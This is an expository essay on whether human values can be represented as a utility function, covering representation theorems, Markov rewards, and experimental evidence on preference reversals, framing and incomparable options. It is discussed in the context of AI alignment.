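# Whether Human Values Can Be Written as a Utility Function, and Whether They Are Constructs of Language

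## The question and the terms it uses

Values such as justice and kindness are, on one view, concepts that people learn mainly from language, much as they learn what counts as a chair. Concepts of that kind have blurred edges and pull against one another. If human values are like this, there may be nothing exact for a utility function to describe. (A utility function is a rule that gives each option a real number, with higher numbers for the options that someone prefers.)

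Beren Millidge, whose background is in neuroscience and machine learning, argued for this view in his April 2023 essay *The Computational Anatomy of Human Values*. He sees no reason to expect values to be more mathematically coherent than the concept of "a chair". He thinks that moral philosophers who hope to distil people's judgments of right and wrong into one coherent system are looking for a system that does not exist. He calls his account speculative and almost certainly wrong in many respects, but right at its core.

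Millidge puts his view most sharply in a comment on Jessica Taylor's essay *A case for AI alignment being difficult*, where he calls the task of representing values as a mathematical utility function "verging on impossible" because values are "mostly linguistic constructs existing in the latent space and not in reality". A linguistic construct is a concept that people form and pass on mainly through language, and Millidge uses "linguistic" broadly, for abstract concepts that language shapes. He thinks almost any abstract goal raises the same difficulty, even the stock example of an AI system told to make as many paperclips as possible. But in the same comment he predicts that advanced AI systems will use a *learnt* utility function, which takes the system's own internal representations as input, and that such a function can represent human values. He therefore objects to the idea that values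 already have a mathematical form which someone could state, but doesn't reject utility functions altogether.

The dispute matters to people who want AI systems to pursue human values, because developers already train these systems on numbers that represent human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would choose and scores each answer. Developers then train the first model to produce high-scoring answers. IEAI (2026), the AI ethics institute of the Technical University of Munich, considers such methods important because they let practitioners assign values to options based on people's expressed preferences.

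It is less clear what the scores measure. Ahmed, Birhane, Kay and colleagues annotated 94 papers on value alignment for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. Taylor thinks talk of alignment is incoherent without at least a preliminary definition of human values. A designer who waits for the right formula will never find it if values have no exact order, but if they do have one, settling for a rough score may mean giving up on a formula that could be found.

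### Preferences, numbers and models of the world

A preference ordering ranks options by someone's preference, without assigning them numbers. A man who would rather have curry than pasta tonight, and pasta rather than soup, has a preference ordering over three suppers. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, the ordering consists only of the agent's preferences between each pair of options.

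A utility function expresses the ranking in numbers, such as 3 for curry, 2 for pasta and 1 for soup. As long as only the order counts, 90, 2 and 1 would describe the same man equally well, and the wide gap would not mean that he strongly prefers curry. The theory also does not determine what he prefers. Arbital's *Utility function* points out that nothing in the theory requires chocolate ice cream to have more utility than vanilla, and that it is entirely separate from utilitarianism, a moral philosophy with a similar name.

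A world model is the internal picture of the world that a person or an AI system uses to predict and plan. A commuter uses hers when she sees snow at breakfast, expects delays, and leaves twenty minutes early.

Much of a world model consists of learned representations. A latent space is the space of those representations, in which a brain or a neural network places related concepts near each other. For example, people asked for a word that goes with "nurse" are much more likely to say "doctor" or "hospital" than "gravel". A neural network represents each concept as a long list of numbers, so an engineer can calculate how near two concepts are.

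A latent variable is a quantity in a world model that we infer but never observe directly, such as a friend's happiness. We see that she laughs less than she used to, answers messages late and has cancelled dinner twice, and we infer that she is unhappy.

"Latent" can thus describe either a position in a learned space of concepts or an unobserved quantity in a probabilistic model. Millidge uses both meanings. He places values in the latent space of the world model, and he also describes planning as conditioning on "other concepts, or latent variables". The difference affects what he is claiming. A position in a latent space is a fact about the mind or network that did the learning, and different experience would have produced a different position. A latent variable is usually a guess about something outside the guesser, and the guess can be wrong. For example, someone might think a friend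 is unhappy when she only has toothache. Her happiness is real even though others cannot observe it directly, so calling kindness "latent" leaves open whether it is real.

Latent variables do not depend on words either. A commenter on *Towards a less bullshit model of semantics* gives the example of a child who sees a lot of teddy bears, forms a concept of them, and only later attaches a word to it.

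### Four questions about two jobs

Ruth has two job offers. One pays well and is a day's journey away. The other pays modestly and is ten minutes' drive from her father, who is ill and getting worse. Anyone who asks whether a utility function can capture her values may be asking any of these:

- Do people behave as if they were maximising a utility function?
- Does any function exist that ranks options as their values do?
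- Could anyone write that function down, or could a machine learn it?
- Could anyone apply it to the real world?

Suppose that Ruth takes the job near her father. An observer who wants to know whether she behaves like a maximiser learns almost nothing from this, because every function that gives the nearby job the higher number fits the choice. The observer needs a long run of her choices, and needs to know whether she would have accepted the distant job, on the same terms, if the letter had come a week earlier or the recruiter had described it differently. If her choices are consistent, they fit a utility function whatever goes on in her head. In the ice cream example in Arbital's article, two functions that differ in how much an agent wants chocolate can fit the same visible preferences, and the agent may represent neither of them. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*,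 contrasts a mentalistic interpretation, which treats utilities as psychologically real, with a behaviouristic one, which treats them as mere representations of an agent's preferences. When Millidge writes that humans lack the wiring to be true utility maximisers, he contradicts the mentalistic interpretation. The behaviouristic one could still hold if he is right about the wiring, though he also has evidence against it from how people behave.

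Whether a suitable function exists depends on what Ruth's values favour, which may differ from what she does. With only two options, the function is easy to construct, because if her values favour the nearby job, it can assign 1 to that job and 0 to the other. Problems arise when neither job is better by her values but the two are not equal either, or when a ranking of thousands of options is circular. The axioms of utility theory state the conditions a ranking must meet to avoid these problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in many everyday cases people neither have nor need a complete ranking.

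It also matters which of Ruth's motives count as her values. Taylor assumes that the human brain contains one or more approximate utility maximisers, and by "values" she means what they maximise. She distinguishes in-built motives from what people learn from their culture to endorse, and thinks it was a mistake to use one word for both. Ruth's pull towards her father may be an old attachment, a duty she has learned to profess, or both. Ranking her options by the attachment may give a different order from ranking them by the duty.

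Suppose next that Ruth's values do rank every option. To write the ranking down by hand, someone would have to specify how much salary makes up for a missed visit, how that amount changes as her father declines, whether it changes if a brother lives nearby, and so on, including for cases nobody has yet imagined. The alternative is to collect many human judgments and train a network to predict the next one. Millidge has little hope for writing the ranking by hand but is fairly hopeful about learning it, because he thinks values are "highly compressible" even if nobody can specify them perfectly, and because language models already represent values as people express them in text.

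Taylor doubts that predicting people's judgments captures their values. A trainer can see whether a robot has washed the dishes without breaking them, but can't check an estimate of someone's values the same way, because values are states of mind. People also sometimes misreport what they want. A commenter on *A case for AI alignment being difficult* asked in reply how Taylor thinks children infer values, if not from examples.

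The function is also hard to apply. Suppose Ruth asks an AI assistant to choose whichever job lets her be there for her father. The assistant has to work out which possible futures fit that description, and whether they include ones with a video call every night, flights home every second weekend, or a nurse paid for by the higher salary. Taylor points out that an AI system may divide the world into different things and properties than people do, which makes it hard to specify what in the system's world model corresponds to the human's goal. Many human values also refer to the person who holds them. Taylor gives the example of a woman who wants good food in her own stomach, where a helper who copied the wish would feed himself. Millidge is unimpressed by this last problem, because hardly any humans have trouble with it "except for people trying to formalise it into math". Taylor replies that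 an AI system could understand whom the wish refers to and still not care, so the designers would still have to specify the goal correctly.

Millidge gives six reasons for denying that humans are utility maximisers, and they bear on different questions. Two concern behaviour, namely that people do not optimise strongly for anything except perhaps basic drives such as food and water, and that they often act against the values they profess. The third is that people's values contradict one another and depend on the situation, which is evidence about whether a ranking exists at all. The fourth is that people often do not know what they want out of life. This makes it hard to write the ranking down by asking them, though the ranking might still exist. The fifth is that people change their values, sometimes dramatically, after a conversation or a move into another culture. That is compatible with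 a function that fits a person this year, but counts against one that would fit them for life. The last is that most widely held ethical outlooks are not solely about consequences. This affects what the options are, since a function can assign numbers to acts, such as keeping a promise, as well as to outcomes.

### Barriers in principle

A barrier in principle is an obstacle that no amount of data, computing power or ingenuity could remove. For example, nobody can find the largest prime number, because Euclid proved that there is none. Counting the trees of Siberia, by contrast, is possible in principle but would take enormous effort. People who say that values "cannot" be written as a utility function may mean either kind of obstacle. A "no" to one of the four questions does not settle the other three.

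A smoker who wants to quit but lights another cigarette is acting against his values, even though it is clear how they rank the options. A wine taster may rank a hundred bottles consistently without knowing a formula that would reproduce her ranking. Such a formula may still exist, and a machine might learn it from her scores.

One "no" partly carries over. If Ruth's values leave the two jobs unranked, nobody can, even in principle, write a function that ranks every option exactly as her values do. Someone could still train a function that matches her ranking wherever she has one, just as engineers build image classifiers that tell chairs from tables without an exact definition of a chair. How much such an approximation would leave out depends on how many of her choices resemble the one between the two jobs.

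Success on one question also does not guarantee success on the other. Ruth's assistant might have a function that scores every description of her life exactly as she would, with "she was there for her father" near the top. The function would still be of little use to her if the assistant could not tell whether a phone call on Tuesday evening counted as being there for him.

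## When a set of preferences has a utility function

A utility function can express a preference ordering over a finite list of options exactly when the ordering is complete and transitive. An ordering is complete if, for any two options, it ranks one above the other or makes them exactly equal in value. It is transitive if preferring A to B and B to C means also preferring A to C.

The economics lecture notes *Preference and Utility* (2018) prove this by constructing the function. Each option's number is the count of options no better than it, including itself. Suppose a woman planning a holiday prefers Lisbon to Oslo and Oslo to Leeds, and ranks Leeds and Hull equally. Leeds and Hull get 2 each, Oslo gets 3 and Lisbon gets 4. The method works for any such list. By transitivity, whatever is no better than Oslo is also no better than Lisbon, so Lisbon's count includes everything in Oslo's.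 It also includes Lisbon, which Oslo's doesn't, so it is higher.

Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, get the same result by repeatedly removing the worst remaining options and numbering each option by the round in which they remove it. Their example is a customer choosing among 2,000 cinema seats who wants to sit as far back as possible and, within a row, as far to the left as possible. The front-row seat on the far right gets 1 and the back-row seat on the far left gets 2,000.

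Both conditions are also necessary, because the order of the numbers a utility function assigns is complete and transitive. Osborne and Rubinstein show how someone who weighs several considerations can violate either condition. A parent who ranks one plan above another only when all her children agree has no ranking when they disagree, so her preferences are incomplete. A person who prefers whichever option ranks higher on at least two of three criteria can violate transitivity. If the criteria rank three options as a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b, then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each time by two to one.

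The construction does not depend on where the ranking came from or whether any principle lies behind it. Even a random ranking of a hundred options would have a utility function. So even if Millidge is right that values are no more mathematically coherent than the concept of a chair, a utility function may still exist. His argument rules one out only if values also contradict one another in ways that leave gaps or cycles in the ranking.

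### Infinitely many options

Counting the options worse than a given one fails when there are infinitely many of them. Another method works if the options can be listed one after another, even endlessly. Dean, in *Utility Maximization 2*, goes down the list and gives each option a number that matches its rank among the options already numbered. An option ranked between those numbered 3 and 4 can get 3.5, and there is always room because another number lies between any two.

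Every text that anyone could write can be put in such a list, ordered by length and then alphabetically. If values are linguistic constructs that apply to situations as people describe them in words, a complete and transitive ranking of all those descriptions has a utility function, however many there are.

When options differ in a quantity that varies continuously, so that nobody can list all its values, a complete and transitive ordering may have no utility function. The standard example is a lexicographic ordering, which, like a dictionary, ranks by one thing first and uses another only to break ties. Any gain in the first good then outweighs every gain in the second. Suppose the cleanliness of air can take any value on a continuous scale, and a woman with bad lungs ranks houses by how clean their air is, considering whether there is a garden only when the air is equally clean.

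Suppose she had a utility function. At each level of cleanliness, it would give a house with a garden a higher number than a house without one, leaving a gap between the two numbers. The gaps for different levels can't overlap, because she prefers even a house without a garden at the cleaner level to a house with a garden at the dirtier level. Every gap contains a fraction, so each level can be matched with a fraction of its own. Fractions can be put in a list, so the levels could be too. But there are too many levels to list, so she can't have a utility function.

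The economist Gérard Debreu found a condition, called continuity, that excludes such cases. Roughly, a continuous preference ordering has no sudden jumps. More exactly, if every option in a sequence is at least as good as some option B, and the sequence closes in on a particular option, then that option must also be at least as good as B. The same must hold for "no better than B". The woman's ordering fails this test. If B is a house with a garden where the air scores 50, she prefers houses without gardens where the air scores 50.1, 50.01, 50.001 and so on to B. These close in on a house without a garden where the air scores exactly 50, which she likes less than B.

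Debreu's theorem is that a preference ordering over bundles of one or more goods has a continuous utility function if and only if it is complete, transitive and continuous. *Preference and Utility* proves the harder half, that these conditions guarantee such a function, for someone who always wants more of everything. The utility of nine apples and four pears, for example, comes from a bundle with equal amounts of both that she finds exactly as good. Four of each is worse and nine of each is better, so some amount in between must be exactly as good, because her preferences are continuous. If that amount is six, the utility of the original bundle is 6.

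Some orderings that jump still have a utility function, though not a continuous one. If a gambler only cares whether he has any money left, a function that assigns 1 to some money and 0 to none describes his preferences. A lexicographic ordering can also have a utility function, as the cinema example shows. According to Zheng's *A Note on Utility Representations of Lexicographic Preferences*, it has one exactly when every good except the last comes in amounts that someone could list. If the woman measures the cleanliness of the air with a meter that shows tenths, she can score each house by doubling the number of tenths and adding 1 for a garden.

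*Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* (Easwaran 2014) describes preferences that no utility function can represent, even if outcomes are measured more coarsely. A person entering heaven chooses a whole number for how good each of infinitely many days will be. She prefers one future to another if it is better on all but finitely many days. Given any list of futures, even an infinite one, she can construct a future that beats them all by making day n better than day n of each of the first n futures on the list. But from any set of real numbers without a highest member, one can list numbers so that every member of the set is exceeded by some number on the list. So if a utility function represented her preferences, there would be a list of futures that no single future could beat, which contradicts the construction.

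These are barriers in principle, but they have little to do with vagueness. The woman's rule for choosing a house is exact, and it can be expressed with a pair of numbers for each house, though not with a single real number. Someone who holds that no amount of comfort makes up for any loss of liberty has preferences of the same form. The lack of a utility function is therefore not evidence that values have no mathematical order, and the ranking from the hat shows that a set of preferences can have a utility function without any deeper order.

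### Gambles

So far only the order of the numbers has counted. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that the sizes of the gaps between them can have a meaning as well, if a person also ranks gambles. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, restate their four axioms. The first two are completeness and transitivity, which must now hold for gambles as well. The other two concern any gambles A, B and C, with a certain outcome counting as a gamble too:

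- **Independence:** A is at least as good as B if and only if a gamble that yields A with some probability and C otherwise is at least as good as one that yields B with the same probability and C otherwise.
- **Continuity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, there is a probability p at which B is exactly as good as a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.

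A man who prefers curry to pasta satisfies independence if he also prefers a coin toss between curry and soup to one between pasta and soup.

By the theorem, a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function u meets two conditions. First, the person considers A at least as good as B exactly when u(A) is at least u(B). Second, the utility of a gamble equals its expected utility, which is the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

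Ruth's job offers show how to find the numbers. Suppose she prefers the modest job near her father to the distant one, but would most like a senior post with the nearby employer at the higher salary. To apply for the senior post she must turn down the modest job, and if she fails she will have to take the distant one. Let the senior post have a utility of 1 and the distant job 0. Ruth considers what chance of success would make applying exactly as good as taking the modest job, and decides it is 70%. Applying then has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, so the modest job also has a utility of 0.7.

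This procedure, called the standard gamble, yields predictions. If Ruth learns that her chance of success is 50%, applying has an expected utility of only 0.5, so she should keep the modest job. If her chance is 80%, she should apply.

The theorem's proof extends the same idea to every gamble. For example, she finds the modest job as good as a 70% chance of the senior post with the distant job otherwise. By independence, she can replace the modest job with that 70% gamble wherever it appears. An even chance of the modest job or the distant one must therefore be worth as much to her as a 35% chance of the senior post with the distant job otherwise. Any gamble can be reduced like this to a chance of the best outcome with the worst otherwise, and she prefers whichever gamble gives her the higher chance of the best.

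The function is unique except for its scale and zero point, like temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each leaves the preferences unchanged. Ruth's 0, 0.7 and 1 could become 20, 90 and 120, and an even chance of the best or worst outcome would then have a utility of 70, still below 90. Squaring her original utilities isn't allowed, because the resulting 0, 0.49 and 1 preserve the order but wrongly predict that she would apply at even odds. Similarly, 3, 2, 1 and 90, 2, 1 for curry, pasta and soup no longer describe the same man. With 3, 2, 1, he gives up guaranteed pasta only for a better than even chance of curry against soup, while with 90, 2, 1 he accepts any chance of curry above 1 in 89.

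There is evidence that people's choices violate the axioms, but the axioms also rule out some values that people seem to hold. Completeness allows a person to find two options equally good, but not to find them incomparable. Bowling and colleagues stress this distinction and cite the philosopher Ruth Chang's discussion of whether justice and mercy are comparable. Easwaran's example is a person torn between a life in the army and a life in the priesthood, which may be too different for any overall comparison. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that rewards can express only goals without such incomparability, and that people who write goals as rewards should know about this limit.

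Continuity fails for anyone who refuses to accept any chance of some terrible outcome in exchange for an ordinary gain. Suppose she prefers £11 to £10, but prefers £10 to any gamble in which she might betray a friend. Then no probability makes her indifferent between £10 and a gamble that yields either £11 or the betrayal. Bowling and colleagues note that dropping this axiom leads to utilities made of several numbers.

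Some goals with a fixed limit break independence. A taxi company might want as much income as possible, provided that its expected energy use stays within 10 units a trip. Plan A uses 10 units and earns £6, while plan B uses 12 and earns £10, so the company must choose A. If each plan is mixed evenly with a third that uses 4 units and earns nothing, the mixture with A uses 7 units on average and earns £3, while the mixture with B uses 8 and earns £5. Both mixtures are within the limit, so the company now prefers the one with B. Independence rules out this reversal, because both plans were mixed with the same third plan in the same proportion. Bowling and colleagues show that such goals can violate continuity as well. The limit is easy to write as a second function, so the difficulty is again in expressing the whole goal as one number.

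### How finely to describe the options

A utility function can also be too easy to find. For example, a man might walk round a lamp post all day, whatever anyone offers him. If the options are complete histories of everything that happens and everything he does, he perfectly maximises the function that assigns 1 to each history in which he does, at every moment, exactly what he would in fact do, and 0 to every other history. Anyone could construct a function in the same way for any other person, or for an object such as a falling stone.

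Circular preferences disappear just as easily when we distinguish the options more finely. Suppose a collector would pay a pound to swap a Monet print for a Degas, another to swap the Degas for a Renoir, and a third to swap the Renoir for the Monet. If we count owning the Monet after the Renoir as a different option from owning it at the start, he never returns to an option he has given up, so his preferences contain no circle.

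Philosophers often defend expected utility against apparent counterexamples by describing the outcomes in more detail. Wolfgang Schwarz recalls two such counterexamples in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*. Amartya Sen imagined a polite guest who prefers the second-largest slice of cake. He takes the small slice when offered a small and a medium one, but takes the medium one if his host adds a large slice, so no ranking of slices by size fits his choices. Mark Machina imagined a mother who, to be fair, would rather toss a coin to decide which of her two children gets a treat than simply hand it to either, although the toss can't have a higher expected utility than both of its outcomes. Both problems go away once "taking the largest slice" and "getting the treat after a fair toss" count as separate outcomes.

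Lara Buchak, Jean Baccelli and Philippe Mongin object that if theorists may redescribe outcomes without limit, expected utility theory becomes trivial. As a limit, John Broome proposed distinguishing two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Schwarz rejects this limit. He imagines someone who irrationally prefers one of two outcomes that don't differ in any way that matters, and who would even pay to get it. Under Broome's rule, her utility function gives both outcomes the same value, so her choice is irrational according to the theory. Schwarz thinks her desire is irrational but her choice serves it perfectly well.

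Schwarz also thinks the dispute is largely about words. Economists want to predict what people buy, so they treat utility as a function of material goods, which may turn out not to fit people's choices. Philosophers want a general account of how someone with given goals and beliefs should act, and they count everything the person ultimately cares about as part of utility. Schwarz accepts that any behaviour then fits the theory, because an agent's only goal could be to behave in just that way. He denies that finer descriptions of outcomes are ad hoc, since every version of the theory needs some definition of an outcome, and he sees no reason why a list of material goods should be the default.

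Schwarz's point protects the theory, but it makes the claim that human values fit a utility function empty unless someone fixes in advance which differences between options count. The function then has to give the same number to options that differ only in other ways. The lamp-post function isn't restricted like this, so nobody can use it to predict what the man would do in a new situation. By contrast, a function that scores the guest's options by slice size and by whether he took the largest can make a wrong prediction about tomorrow's dinner. Real preferences may not fit any function if a designer describes options coarsely. With very fine descriptions some function fits, but past judgments put few restrictions on the numbers it assigns to new cases.

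Even a function that predicts well need not describe anything in the person's mind, and on the behaviouristic interpretation, which Easwaran treats as orthodox, it isn't meant to. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, point out that one can represent a cash machine as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes keeps all his preferences, but the beliefs and desires behind them are replaced with those of his enemy Moriarty. The theorem would give him the same probabilities and utilities as before, but they would no longer match what he believes and wants.

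Meacham and Weisberg think that defining utility as whatever drives a person's choices makes the notion uninteresting. A dieter who gives in to a craving would then have maximised his utility, as would anyone else who acted on an impulse, so we could no longer use the theory to criticise such choices. They describe Jones, who wants above all to drink the glass of whisky in front of him but pours it down the sink. His behaviour could still fit a puritan's utility function. An AI system that learned Jones's values by fitting a function to his behaviour might keep whisky from him.

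### Rewards given step by step

In reinforcement learning, an AI system receives a numerical reward after each step and learns to maximise the expected total. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that all goals and purposes can be understood as maximising such a total. Usually the reward is Markov, meaning it depends only on the current step. A Markov reward cannot express everything that a function over whole histories can.

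*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves this with an example that has two states and two actions, where the task is to choose each action in exactly one state. For example, a robot might clean the kitchen and then the hall, and be able to mop or vacuum in each. Its owner wants one room mopped and the other vacuumed, and doesn't mind which. The reward depends only on the room and what the robot does there.

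The two acceptable plans are to mop the kitchen and vacuum the hall, or to vacuum the kitchen and mop the hall. The two unacceptable plans are to mop both rooms or to vacuum both. Each pair of plans includes mopping and vacuuming each room once, so when rewards are added across steps, both pairs earn the same total. If the acceptable plans earn 10 each, the unacceptable ones earn 20 between them, and at least one earns 10 or more. So no choice of rewards makes both acceptable plans better than both unacceptable ones.

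The same problem arises for a robot that should always move in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction it picks. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general rule that a set of behaviours can be exactly the best ones under some Markov reward only if each state has a list of permitted actions and every combination of permitted actions is acceptable. A Markov reward also cannot make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only best strategy, because always playing rock would earn just as much.

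Abel and colleagues also tested how common such tasks are. They drew random sets of acceptable behaviours in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable behaviours became more different from one another. Their method efficiently finds a suitable reward whenever one exists and otherwise reports that there is none, but it needs a complete description of a finite environment. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

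Bowling and colleagues identify the extra condition that makes a Markov reward possible. They start from preferences over whole histories that satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. A reward for each step then always exists, because one can set it to the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. But this reward depends on the entire past. For a reward that depends only on the current step, they add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. It says that putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on that step. Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if the utility of a history that begins with step t and continues with h has the form

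u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h),

where r(t) is the reward for the step. The robot's owner violates the fifth axiom. After a mopped kitchen she prefers a vacuumed hall to a mopped one, and after a vacuumed kitchen she prefers the reverse. A factor between 0 and 1 can weaken a preference or cancel it, but can't reverse it. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, find that a plain sum of rewards requires a still stricter condition, which Bowling and colleagues show is equivalent to a factor of exactly 1 at every step.

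Many human values, like the owner's, depend on what happened earlier. Whether someone should hand over £50 may depend on whether they borrowed it last week, and whose turn it is to wash up depends on who did it yesterday. A Markov reward can handle these cases if the current state includes a record of the debt or of yesterday's washing up. Bowling and colleagues cite later work by Abel and others that solves the two-state example by adding information to the state in this way. The limit is therefore a barrier in principle only if the description of the state is fixed. A complete record of the past would always be enough, but Bowling and colleagues warn that an agent with limited memory and computing power may be unable to calculate a reward that depends on all of it. The designer therefore has to decide which parts of the past to record, so she needs to know which parts matter to the people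 whose values she is trying to express.

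## Where human preferences break the conditions

Two of Millidge's six observations are that people's values contradict one another and that people often don't know what they want. Either could mean that there is no ranking for a utility function to express. Contradictory values might lead a person to rank options in a circle, or in a different order each time someone asks. A person who doesn't know what she wants may have no ranking to discover.

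### Choosing and pricing

If a utility function describes someone's preferences, the bet she would choose is also the bet she would charge more to give up. *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) describes pairs of bets for which this often fails. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94.

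In one experiment, 173 male students chose between a safe bet and a long shot in several pairs, and about an hour later gave the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. They chose the safe bet about half the time. But 127 of them, or 73%, asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but asking more for the safe bet, was rare, and 83% of the students never made it. Indifference doesn't explain the pattern, because students who reversed their preferences had rated them just as strong as students who didn't.

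Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and don't lower it enough, whereas people choosing between two bets have no such starting point. Their second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this. When the long shot's prize was larger relative to the safe bet's, more students bid higher for the long shot than for the safe bet, but the prizes had no effect on their choices. The losses affected their choices but not their bids. Students chose the safe bet 73% of the time when the long shot carried the larger loss, and 34% when it carried the smaller one. A later eye-tracking study, *Attentional shifts and preference reversals*, provides direct evidence that attention also contributes to the reversals.

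In case students with nothing at stake had simply been careless, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino, where a professional dealer ran the game and people played with their own money. Forty-four people finished it, including seven who worked as dealers themselves. They chose the safe bet 229 times, and in 185 of those cases (81%) they then put a higher price on the long shot. The players also said how much they would pay to avoid bets on which they could expect to lose. Among these bets, in 76% of the cases where they had chosen the long shot, they would have paid more to avoid it than to avoid the safe bet. This rules out the possibility that players were just asking high prices for bets they wanted to play, since that habit would have made reversals rarer among losing bets.

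The economists David Grether and Charles Plott expected the effect to disappear with stronger incentives and stricter controls, but it persisted. One explanation is that people's preferences are circular. A woman might prefer the long shot to a certain $5, the $5 to the safe bet, and the safe bet to the long shot. Her prices and her choice would then all be accurate, and no utility function could represent them. Loomes and Pogrebna tested this in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (2017). They had people choose many times between a bet and various sums of money, and worked out from those choices what the bet was worth to them. The reversals largely disappeared, but came back strongly when the same people named their prices directly.

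People were fairly consistent both when they chose and when they set prices, but the two tasks gave different rankings. A utility function might fit either ranking quite well. It is hard to say which ranking is the person's own, and an AI system that learned from prices could end up with different values from one that learned from choices.

### The same deaths in different words

In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. They told 152 students that one programme would save 200 people, while another had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose to save 200 for certain. Another 155 students read about the same two programmes, described in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die, while under the other there was a one-third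 chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group 78% chose the gamble, so no utility function that depends only on the number of survivors can account for what the majority chose in both groups.

The two groups were different people, so the experiment alone doesn't show that anyone contradicted themselves. Kahneman and Tversky reported in 1984 that the effect persists when the same people answer both versions within a few minutes. Many of those people were puzzled by their conflicting answers. Even after rereading the problems, they wanted to keep both answers and also to be consistent.

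The effect has been replicated, though it seems smaller than it first appeared. The Many Labs project repeated the study with more than 6,000 people in 2014 and found an effect about half as large. That year David Mandel argued that most people take "200 people will be saved" to mean *at least* 200, which would make it a better outcome than 400 deaths. When he wrote "exactly 200", the effect vanished. But Chick, Reyna and Corbin still found strong framing effects in 2016 after they taught people, with examples and quizzes, that the missing numbers were the remainder. If Mandel is right, at least part of the inconsistency disappears once we describe the options as people understood them.

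### Preferences that run in a circle

Tversky looked for circular preferences in 1969 with five gambles. The first offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5. Each later gamble raised the chance by 1 in 24 and cut the prize by 25 cents, so the last offered an 11 in 24 chance of $4. He showed the odds as a shaded part of a disc so that those of neighbouring gambles were hard to tell apart. He expected people to choose the bigger prize when they compared neighbours, but the better odds when they compared the first gamble with the last. From 18 Harvard students he selected eight who had leaned this way in a trial session, and had them make every choice 20 times over several weeks. Most of them showed the circular pattern.

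This evidence is hard to interpret because people often answer the same question differently on different days. In a 1951 experiment described by Loomes and Pogrebna, Mosteller and Nogee offered people a one-third chance of losing 5 cents and a two-thirds chance of winning a sum that varied. One man always refused when the prize was 7 cents, always accepted when it was 16 cents, and sometimes accepted in between. Researchers therefore have to look at which option a person chooses most often, and these most frequent choices can form a circle even if each choice comes from a transitive ranking. This happens if the person's ranking shifts at random among the three orders in the earlier example of three criteria, where two-to-one majorities also produced a circle.

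Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsidered data from Tversky and other studies in *Transitivity of Preferences*, and concluded that there was still no unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences. *Risky decision making*, a 2016 experiment, tested gambles that seemed especially likely to produce circular preferences. Many undergraduates choose a gamble that pays $96 with 85% probability, $90 with 5% and $12 with 10% over one that pays $96 with 90% probability, $14 with 5% and $12 with 5%, although the rejected gamble gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given sum. People might notice this if they compared each gamble with a simpler one in between, and their preferences would then be circular. But after separating true preferences from errors, the researchers found that very few participants, if any, were intransitive.

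In the most recent study, however, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) used both how often and how quickly people chose each option to distinguish real preferences from noise. In two existing datasets, they found that a substantial share of the violations could not have come from transitive preferences plus random error. Circular preferences therefore probably exist, but most of this evidence comes from small gambles that researchers designed to produce them. We can infer little from it about whether anyone ranks honesty, loyalty and kindness in a circle.

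### Careers that nobody can rank

Gaps in a ranking are harder to dismiss, because they seem to arise in some of the most important choices people make. Suppose that Priya can become a lawyer or a graphic designer and, after careful thought, finds neither career better than the other. If she ranked them equally, any small improvement to one would make her prefer it. But when the law firm offers her another £500 a year, she prefers the improved law job to the old one and still doesn't find it better than design. So she didn't rank law and design equally, and she didn't find either better. Completeness requires one or the other, so her preferences violate it. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

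Priya's inability to rank the two careers need not mean that one is better and she just doesn't know which. Chang gave the example in 2002 of a person who compares the taste of a cup of coffee with that of a cup of tea. She may find neither tastier, and still find neither tastier when the tea is slightly more fragrant, although nobody is better placed than she is to know how the drinks taste to her.

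Chang concludes that such options are *on a par*. Her *Human in the Loop!* describes options on a par as comparable and in the same neighbourhood of value overall. Each is better in some respects, but neither is better overall, and they are not equal. She told the student newspaper Cherwell (*Ruth Chang*, 2026) that two lengths or weights must be equal unless one is greater, but that this isn't true of values.

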